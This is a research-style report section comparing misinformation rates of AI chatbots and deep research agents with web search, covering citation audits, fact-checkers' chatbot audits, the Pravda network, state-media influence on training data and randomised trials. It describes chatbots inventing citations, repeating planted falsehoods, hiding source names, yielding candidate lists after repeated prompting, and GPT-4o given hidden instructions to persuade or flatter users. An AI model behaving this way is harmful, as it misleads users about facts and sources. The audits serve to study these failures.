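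Agents also differ in how often they invent links. Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% of the links from deep research agents were probably invented, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But they tested only two agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. Google's agent probably invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%, which is lower than the average for ordinary search.

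Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced how errors get into reports written by three open-source systems. Each system divides the work among several AI agents. Some summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and a main agent assembles the report. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, only 3.8% of excerpts from single pages contained a mistake. Mistakes appeared in 62.0% of sentences when an agent summarised all the results of a search together, and in 70.8% of sentences in the research notes.

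Many of these mistakes were citation faults rather than false statements. For example, an agent might drop a citation or repeat an uncited claim from notes. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% arose in the main agent. About 31% of those were hallucinations, meaning claims the agent added with no basis in its material, which amounts to roughly a quarter of all errors in the reports. The evidence covers only 20 research tasks, and the automated verdicts matched human ones for 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

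*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such errors arise. If the agent has found too little for a section the instructions require, it may fill the gap from memory. If sources conflict, it may rely on the one it found first or the most prominent one, without mentioning the disagreement. The second error would pass a support check because a cited page does back up the claim.

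Specialist subjects are difficult for AI research assistants. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, 10% to 20% of the claims in the investment reports could not be verified from their citations. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six recent systems, including OpenAI's Astra, could tell if anyone had already studied a given research question. Even when the researchers supplied the relevant papers, which ruled out search errors, independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors but also rejected three of the 12 correct claims. In a larger set of such errors, most appeared in answers that correctly said the question was still open, so a reader would reach the right conclusion but be misinformed about what a paper had studied.

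Checking whether the claims in a long report are true is so slow that few evaluations do it, and most figures for deep research agents are support rates instead. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), a single claim could take hours to check, and specialists with PhD-level knowledge of one branch of language-model research were slower and made more errors when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch.

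### How often people misread the pages they open

All these audits measure errors that an AI tool adds when it writes an answer. A list of links adds no such errors, but people who use one have to read the pages themselves and can make similar mistakes, such as picking the wrong river from a tourism website. Few studies measure how often this happens.

One of the few figures comes from OpenAI's quality check of SimpleQA, in which a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and cited sources. Grading software marked 56 of the answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues checked these by hand. The software had misgraded 15, and 28 revealed a problem with the question or the official answer. Of the remaining 13, seven were incomplete and six contradicted the trainer's own source, apparently because the trainer had misread it.

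By that count, the trainers misread a source in 0.6% of answers and made errors of their own in 1.3%. AI Overviews got about 9% of SimpleQA questions wrong, or perhaps 6% if the other errors came from flawed questions. The trainers did much better, but the comparison favours them because the test included only questions whose answers two other trainers had already agreed on and that an AI model had already failed. The trainers were also paid to find the answer, unlike most people who look something up.

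The questions were also easy to answer from a page, because finding a date or a name takes less understanding than working out whether a paragraph about head injuries applies to one's own child. There is no human error rate for that harder kind of reading to compare with the 56.7% of health statements that their cited pages supported.

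## Fact-checkers' audits of chatbots

Fact-checkers and journalists usually test chatbots by asking them about the news and grading each reply. The headline failure rates in recent audits range from 13.9% to 90%, mainly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures. Unlike the NPR and NewsGuard test of foreign propaganda, these audits did not run the same questions through a search engine, so none of them can show on its own whether chatbots mislead people more than search does.

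### How NewsGuard tests chatbots

NewsGuard, whose site ratings several search studies use, has audited the leading chatbots since July 2024. For each audit, its analysts take ten claims from the company's catalogue of proven falsehoods about politics, health, international affairs and businesses. They test each claim with three prompts, so each chatbot gives 30 answers. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the prompts as a neutral question from an "innocent user", a leading question requesting more detail, and an attempt by a "malign actor" to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

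NewsGuard's analysts grade each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" is a non-response. An answer that repeats the false claim and only urges caution counts as misinformation, so NewsGuard is stricter than auditors who put hedged answers in a middle category.

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, give an example from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Social media users shared a flight-tracking screenshot that seemed to show a Chinese cargo plane over Iran. NewsGuard checked the flight histories and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, and the tracking company confirmed this. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran. Six repeated the claim as fact.

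The overall rate is hard to apply to ordinary users because it includes malign prompts, in which someone deliberately asks a chatbot to write up a falsehood. The people at risk from those answers are the ones who read the result. Suppose 35% of all answers in an audit contain the falsehood. If the chatbots fail 60% of the malign prompts, the rate for the other two kinds of prompt is 22.5%. If they fail only 10%, it is 47.5%.

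NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in this subject, because it sells testing to AI companies and licenses its catalogue of false claims to them.

### Did chatbots get worse between 2024 and 2025?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (September 2025) reported that the rate of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The debunk rate therefore rose to 65%, from 51% in NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024).

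The July results, from a month earlier in each year, point the other way. The 2024 figures come from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, and the 2025 figures from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last row of the table is calculated from the rows above it.

| | July 2024 | July 2025 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 30% | 20% | 18% | 35% |
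| Non-responses | 29% | 5% | 31% | 0% |
| Debunks | 41% | 75% | 51% | 65% |
| False answers and non-responses together | 59% | 25% | 49% | 35% |
| False answers as a share of questions answered | 42% | 21% | 26% | 35% |

In the August figures alone, whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how refusals are counted. The share of all questions that got a false answer almost doubled. Among only the questions the chatbots answered, the error rate rose less, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which counts refusals as well as false answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

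How bad a refusal is depends on what the person does next. For the 2024 chatbots to leave as many people with an unchallenged falsehood as the 2025 ones, about 55% of the people they turned away would have had to find one elsewhere (0.18 + 0.31 × 0.55 = 0.35). That percentage seems high for people who go on to use Google, so the older chatbots probably exposed fewer people to falsehoods. But they were also less useful, because they left nearly a third of the questions unanswered and debunked fewer false claims.

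A chatbot that refuses a malign prompt to write a fake story has arguably succeeded, because it has protected other people from the story. Under NewsGuard's published definitions, however, the refusal can still count towards the fail rate. The 49% fail rate for 2024 may therefore make the older chatbots look worse than they were.

NewsGuard attributes the rise to chatbots gaining web search, after which they stopped refusing to answer and began repeating what they found on unreliable sites. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain Perplexity's results. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, yet it debunked every claim in August 2024. A year later, it repeated 46.67% of the claims tested, according to The Decoder. Search results may have come to include more misinformation in the meantime, or the second set of claims may have been harder to debunk.

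Chatbots also differed greatly within the same audit. In August 2025, Claude repeated falsehoods in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 16.67%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's Pi in 56.67%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so a single answer changes its rate by 3.3 percentage points and small gaps mean little, but Claude and ChatGPT differed by nine answers. The overall rate of 35% gives Pi, which few people use, the same weight as ChatGPT.

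The July figures are a stronger reason to doubt that chatbots got worse, because moving the comparison by one month reverses the trend. Between the two July audits, false answers fell by a third, and the error rate among answered questions halved. Each audit tested only ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot got wrong on every prompt would add ten points to the overall rate. The July 2025 audit covered 11 chatbots instead of ten, but one extra chatbot can't account for a 15-point jump the following month.

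Later audits don't settle the matter. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the rate at "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots, lower than in August 2025 but higher than in July 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covered the same 11 products and ten claims, but its public summary does not include an overall rate.

### Everyday news questions

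The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, based their 30 test questions on what their audiences had searched for, rather than on falsehoods. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered them between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The study involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages.

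The organisers removed the assistants' names from the answers, and 271 journalists graded more than 3,000 of them. Some answers were to extra local questions, but the main results come from 2,709 answers to the 30 shared questions.

| Type of significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% counts answers with any significant problem, so it is not a misinformation rate. An answer with every fact right could be counted because it had no links, or because a link led to a page that didn't support it. Other answers were counted because they presented an opinion as fact or added a slant that the source didn't have. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice as many as any other assistant, but 72% of its answers had a sourcing problem. Its accuracy was similar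 to the others', with all four assistants having accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The 20% figure for accuracy is the closest to a misinformation rate, since the journalists were looking for errors that could materially mislead a reader. It is probably somewhat low, because answers that lack essential context can also mislead. Including all such answers would raise it to 34%, or less if some answers had both problems.

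Many of the errors came from outdated information. Pope Francis died in April and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one tester that Francis was the pope. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

Gemini made a more unusual mistake when the Finnish broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It said that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned on a planned eight-day trip. NewsGuard's audits can't catch this kind of error because they test only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score.

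The choice of questions made a large difference here too. 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A few more questions like either of these would have shifted the average noticeably.

The testers also began each question by asking the assistant to use their broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. That instruction may have caused some of the sourcing failures. When Radio France's tester asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as evidence.

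However, the broadcasters temporarily removed the technical blocks that stop some AI companies from accessing their articles, so the chatbots may have had better sources than usual. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI's audit of six chatbots, attributes differences in how often the chatbots cited the BBC at least partly to whether their developers respected the BBC's restrictions.

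### Changes since the first BBC round

The BBC had run a smaller version of the study in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so a fair comparison uses only its results, which cover 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

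The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and missing context from 22% to 13%. Given the sample sizes, the margin of error on the first two changes is roughly seven or eight points, so the overall improvement is probably real, but the change in accuracy could be chance. Much of that change came from Gemini, whose significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

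The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, so the switch to free versions in the second may hide some progress. But the second round's organisers had to choose their questions further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories. Chatbots tend to do badly on those, so this change may make progress look greater than it was.

### Asking the same question every day

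Most auditors ask each question once, although a chatbot may give a different answer on another day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* assesses their answers to 22 questions for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation).

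The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which could mislead people in other parts about their rights.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day can reveal errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the error, while one who asks every day for ten weeks will almost certainly see it. Repetition also shows whether a chatbot is always wrong about a few things or occasionally wrong about many, though it doesn't necessarily change the average error rate.

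Full Fact (2026) got worse results when it asked about fakes and rumours. Its August 2026 analysis found that multiple models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images and wars. This is consistent with the benchmark, because a question about voter ID has an official answer on a government website, while a new fake image may have no reliable page about it.

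Chatbots made some of the errors after Full Fact had written about the claims, so publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

### Election questions

The highest headline failure rate comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error.

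The 90% figure has the same weakness as the EBU's 45%, because it can include accurate answers that failed on bias or sources. The 36% figure is more relevant to misinformation, but, like the share of fully supported answers, it depends on how many claims each answer contains. A long answer with one wrong date counts the same as a short answer that is entirely wrong.

The consultancy Dewey Square Group studied AI tools' answers to voting questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and NPR reported the results on the eve of the November 2026 midterms. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the researchers put real voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9%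 of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

Error rates again differed greatly between products. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. The other four products would average about 7% if all seven answered the same number of questions. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Claude had been among the best performers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, so a chatbot that rarely repeats false rumours isn't necessarily good at finding current deadlines.

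Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had run some tests through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared answers from the interface with those on Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

NPR also separately tested whether chatbots would suggest candidates to three imaginary New York voters. All five chatbots refused at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave lists to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI called this an attempt to elicit a particular response and said it didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests for who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from September. These are reasonable points about how common such lists are, but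 they don't affect the 13.9%, because the study of voting information asked about procedures. A list of suggested candidates may also be undesirable without containing anything false.

Chatbots can also mislead voters by leaving out information. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI answered common voter questions. CyberScoop reports that ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A voter could wrongly conclude that the missing candidates weren't running.

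### Headline rates and factual errors

The audits look less contradictory when the comparison leaves out problems such as bias and missing links.

| Audit | Questions | Headline rate | Narrower measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten known falsehoods, with three prompts each | 35% repeated the falsehood | – |
| BBC and EBU, May–June 2025 | Popular news questions | 45% had any significant problem | 20% had a significant accuracy problem |
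| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | Nearly 36% had at least one factual error |
| IFPG, October 2026 | How to vote | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

The figures still aren't directly comparable. For example, Forum AI counted any factual error, while the BBC and EBU counted only errors that could materially mislead. The audits also tested models of different ages, so the table can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026.

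These audits also can't show how web search would have done, which probably depends on the question. In May 2025, a search for the pope's name would very likely have brought up Leo XIV. A search for a voter registration deadline would probably have led to a state election website. In the States United test, ChatGPT and Google's AI linked to such websites less than 40% of the time. For questions like these, an official page already has the answer, and a chatbot can easily do worse than a list of links.

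*The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au, which NewsGuard scores 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, had both published the false story about the Chinese cargo plane. Someone who searched the web that week could have read it on a reputable publisher's site and been as misinformed as someone who asked one of the six chatbots.

<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: (1) The BMJ Open health audit is missing because none of the supplied pages covers it. (2) S2, a copy of an NPR article, is not used, because the researcher's note says the tool bars NPR's pages, copies included; the voting study is told from Bot Mutiny's summary. (3) Full Fact's count of 39 major errors is left out because it appears only in the researcher's note, not in the page text. (4) No overall rate for NewsGuard's May 2026 audit was available. -->

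## Planted falsehoods and topics with few reliable pages

The false story about the Chinese cargo plane spread through social media and established news sites. Other falsehoods were published in bulk by people hoping that search engines and AI tools would pick them up.

People planted falsehoods in search results before AI research assistants existed. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* cites a 2023 study of pro-Kremlin attempts to manipulate search results, partly through sites posing as think tanks. An AI research assistant that searches the web has the same weakness, because it answers from the pages it retrieves. Planted text can also end up in the model's training data. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that planting pages for retrieval works on the live web straight away. Influence through training takes longer and leaves no link to check.

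Both routes work best in a data void. An invented story tends to create one, because reliable outlets have no reason to write about something that never happened. SEE Check, a fact-checking network in south-eastern Europe, describes an invented disease called "Bixonomania". If nobody had discovered that the disease was invented, more papers could have cited the original paper until the disease seemed to have several independent sources.

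### The Pravda network

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, had already concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people.

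*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) describes a NewsGuard audit that tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. Each chatbot received a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt for each story, for a total of 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in about 48% and were inconclusive in 18%. According to Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian site United24 Media, 56 answers (12%) linked directly to Pravda articles.

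Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The links appeared in answers to just five of the questions.

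| Type of question | Example | Answers | With a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three about well-known claims | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five that closely matched Pravda stories | "Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia?" | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they can find little else, and that these data voids explain the citations better than deliberate "grooming" of the models does. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation.

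Differences in the prompts could explain the gap between the two headline rates. The Harvard questions were all neutral, while two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign. If chatbots repeat a falsehood in 5% of answers to neutral questions, they would have to do so in about 47% of answers to the other two kinds to reach NewsGuard's overall rate of 33%. That is high but not implausible for prompts that assume the falsehood or ask the chatbot to write it up. The studies also used different chatbots and claims. Counting direct links to Pravda takes less judgement, and on that measure the two studies are fairly close, at 12% and 8%.

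The data-void explanation fits the links well but the false answers less well. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda, so its errors may have come from training data, other websites or hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely, partly because several chatbots failed on the same questions, but they didn't test this.

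Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations. A network that publishes stories in bulk on every subject would show up in answers mainly where nobody else had written anything, which is the pattern in the table. None of the 96 answers about well-covered claims linked to Pravda, despite its bulk publishing. A Lawfare article that discusses NewsGuard's audits describes disinformation as exploiting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

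Links can't show what a model learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda material in Common Crawl, a large web archive that many developers train on, and signs that models had learned from it. Developers can remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that the model's developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions.

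*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a later test that used false claims from a single source. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned fake human rights organisation founded by the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, and asked five models about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine was using soldiers' bodies in meat products. About 52% of the answers rejected the claims in some way, 16.6% repeated them uncritically, endorsed them or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source.

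These claims are so lurid that few reliable outlets would have covered them, which may be why the models did worse than in the Harvard study. The models also differed somewhat from the products that most people use. OpenAI objected that the study tested a retired model available only through its programming interface, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant.

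### How much fact-checks help

Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher mentioned in connection with the NPR test, has found that AI tools err more often on topics with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. If a lack of reliable pages causes these errors, adding such pages should help. The related preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* measures the effect of published corrections, using 2,268 answers from four models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations.

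The models rejected 81% of the fabrications and repeated 3%. The other 16% of answers would have left a user unable to tell whether the claim was true. The models rejected 93% of the claims that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of the rest. These rates imply that roughly three in ten of the fabrications had been debunked.

The 17-point gap may overstate the effect of fact-checks, because fact-checkers tend to choose stories that are already spreading, and other journalists are more likely to have covered those too. But the preprint also has more direct evidence of an effect, because models repeated the particular wording of corrections published before their training ended. If corrections work mainly through training, they will do little against a week-old rumour unless the assistant also finds them in a search.

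### The language of the question

The supply of reliable pages also depends on the language. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims in July 2026. When asked neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. These rates exclude malign prompts, which NewsGuard's usual headline figure includes.

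One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. When asked about it in English, Mistral's assistant answered that there was "no credible, widely reported evidence" of the petition. When asked in Mandarin, it answered yes, "according to multiple media reports", and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

The subject mattered more than the language.

| False claims about | English | Mandarin |
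|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

The Mandarin column averages slightly less than NewsGuard's overall figure of 33%, but the pattern is clear. NewsGuard's explanation for the Taiwan figures, which is close to the Harvard one, is that international media report little local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media supply much of what chatbots find.

The results for individual chatbots are much weaker evidence, because each one answered only 20 of these questions in each language. Meta AI's rise from 10% to 25% is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. The versions tested included Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were both old by July 2026.

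Web search also spreads more misinformation in some languages than in others. In the biolabs audit, Google's results promoted the false story about three times as often in Russian as in English. That gap is far wider than the one NewsGuard found between Mandarin and English, although the two studies measured different things. A Mandarin speaker who switched from chatbots to web search might therefore see just as much state media.

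Chatbots may also reflect state influence that no search result reveals. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. About 1.6% of the dataset's Chinese documents shared long passages with those articles, and the share reached 24% for some political leaders and institutions.

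They then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Commercial models showed a similar slant. Nine human research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, with both answers translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

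The pattern extends beyond China. The study compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the government, relative to their answers in English. The original tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, reran them on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

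These figures are not misinformation rates, because a favourable answer can be true. They do suggest that blocking known propaganda sites would not be enough, since only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, where a developer compiling a blocklist or a careful reader would have trouble recognising the source.

Chinese chatbots add another problem by declining to answer more often than Western ones. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, reported in August that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Those figures include refusals, which Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) put at 24% for the Chinese chatbots and 0.5% for the Western ones. Without refusals, the Chinese chatbots gave false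 answers only slightly more often, to 29% of all questions compared with 23.5%. The gap is wider among the questions they did answer, at about 38% compared with 24%.

The country a model is oriented toward doesn't reliably predict how well it resists disinformation either. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian. When the questions were in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one resisted it most.

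### Whether an assistant filters better than a reader of links

An assistant can warn the user about a bad page, while someone who opens the same page from a list of links reads its claim with no warning. In the Harvard study, 30 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda did not support the false claim. But only one of those 30 identified Pravda as a site known for disinformation, and ten presented its story as one of the "conflicting reports".

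Models sometimes cite sources they have identified as unreliable. Marcus describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could do this with Pravda.

Because an assistant can read many languages, it can find a debunk that the user could never have read, but it can also import falsehoods. Asked in Mandarin about the Taiwanese petition, Copilot cited an English-language site in a network of fake news sites. French government investigators say that Chinese state media employees run the network. DeepSeek, answering a similar question, used the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

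An assistant may also face a data void where a person would not, because many reliable publishers block AI crawlers while state media content "flows freely", according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. If only publishers that block crawlers had covered a question properly, a person could open a good article from the search results, but an assistant such as Gemini could not cite it.

AI assistants can also hide source names that might warn readers. "Multiple media reports" sounds like independent confirmation, whereas a results page would have shown Xinhua's name. Seeing the name helps only readers who know what Xinhua is, and few would recognise an obscure fake news site.

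Chatbots did better than search links in the NPR test, but that test used claims NewsGuard had already debunked. None of the audits in this section also put its questions to a search engine, so it is unclear which tool does better when no correction exists. A chatbot would not have to do very well to beat search links in that situation, because Aslett and colleagues found that searching raised belief in false stories too new for most fact-checkers to have covered.

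Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could label queries that lead to data voids and pass the warning on to the chatbots that use their results. Labeling the queries would in effect revive Google's old warning banner.

<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the section: (1) S14, the Michigan Public copy of NPR's article, is again not used. Earlier researcher's notes said the tool barred NPR's pages, copies included, and asked you to confirm that the copy may be used; no confirmation has come. Wack's finding about sparse reliable sources is therefore told from your brief, without rates, and his working paper on it was not among the pages. (2) For the March 2025 NewsGuard audit, the prompt types, the 450 answers, the 48% and 18% shares and the 56 Pravda links come from the researcher's notes on S19 and S20; the excerpts supplied do not show them, so please check them against the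 full pages. -->

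## Experiments on what people believe and decide

An audit can count the falsehoods a tool shows, but the false-belief rate also depends on what people ask, how much they read and what they accept. To measure the combined effect, researchers can run a randomised trial, assigning some people to an AI tool and others to a search engine, then testing what each group believes or decides. Random assignment matters because people who prefer chatbots may differ from those who prefer Google, and may ask different questions.

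The results so far depend heavily on the task. People who used AI learned roughly as much about political issues as people who used web search, but were worse at naming the medical condition behind a set of symptoms. When choosing between products, AI users did better in one trial and much worse in the part of another where the AI got the facts wrong. Most of the trials used models that are now old, many of which could not search the web.

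### Political beliefs

The AISI trials come closest to measuring false beliefs directly. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports them in full. Only 1,147 of the 2,858 participants were in the comparison with search. The other 1,711 all used GPT-4o in separate trials, which tested the effect of giving the chatbot hidden instructions to persuade users or agree with them.

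In the main comparison, 584 people used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and 563 used an internet search engine. None of the chatbots could search the web. Participants rated eight true and eight false statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), before and after their research. The average ratings barely changed. A chart in the paper shows agreement with true statements rising by 0.13 points with AI and 0.08 with search, and agreement with false statements falling by 0.18 points with AI and 0.10 with search.

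The main analysis also accounts for how ratings changed on topics that people had not researched. With that adjustment, research improved the odds of a higher rating on the seven-point scale by about 30% for true claims relative to false ones (a log-odds estimate of 0.26; e^0.26 ≈ 1.30). The difference between AI and search was 0.02 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

The paper's title describes AI as equally effective, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show equivalence by that standard, the whole interval has to lie inside the range, so that every plausible value is negligible. Their interval is more than twice as wide as the range and extends beyond both ends. They nevertheless count its "fully enclos[ing]" the range as support for there being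 no difference, which is the reverse of what the test requires. A trial with 20 participants would also produce an interval that enclosed the range, because its estimate would be so imprecise, and it would provide almost no evidence about whether there was a difference.

The interval includes differences large enough to matter. The 0.26 is an average of the two groups, so a difference of −0.09 would mean about 0.215 for AI users and 0.305 for searchers, a gain about 30% smaller for AI users. At the other end of the interval, AI users would have gained about two thirds more than searchers.

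The negligible range is very strict, since its limit of 0.05 is only about a fifth of the benefit of doing any research at all. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so even if the two tools were equal, fitting the interval inside the range would take roughly five times as many people. Neither tool seems to have a large advantage on these topics, but the trial could have missed a modest one.

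In the trials of hidden instructions, people whose chatbot was instructed to persuade or agree with them learned about as much as people who had ordinary GPT-4o, but the interval for that difference was also too wide to be conclusive (−0.06 to 0.12). Participants spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their research with a chatbot and 19.8 minutes with a search engine.

The trial's four topics were all long-running political issues with plenty of reliable pages, and the models' training data probably included a lot of text about them. The result may not hold for new rumours. Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased false belief in claims of that kind.

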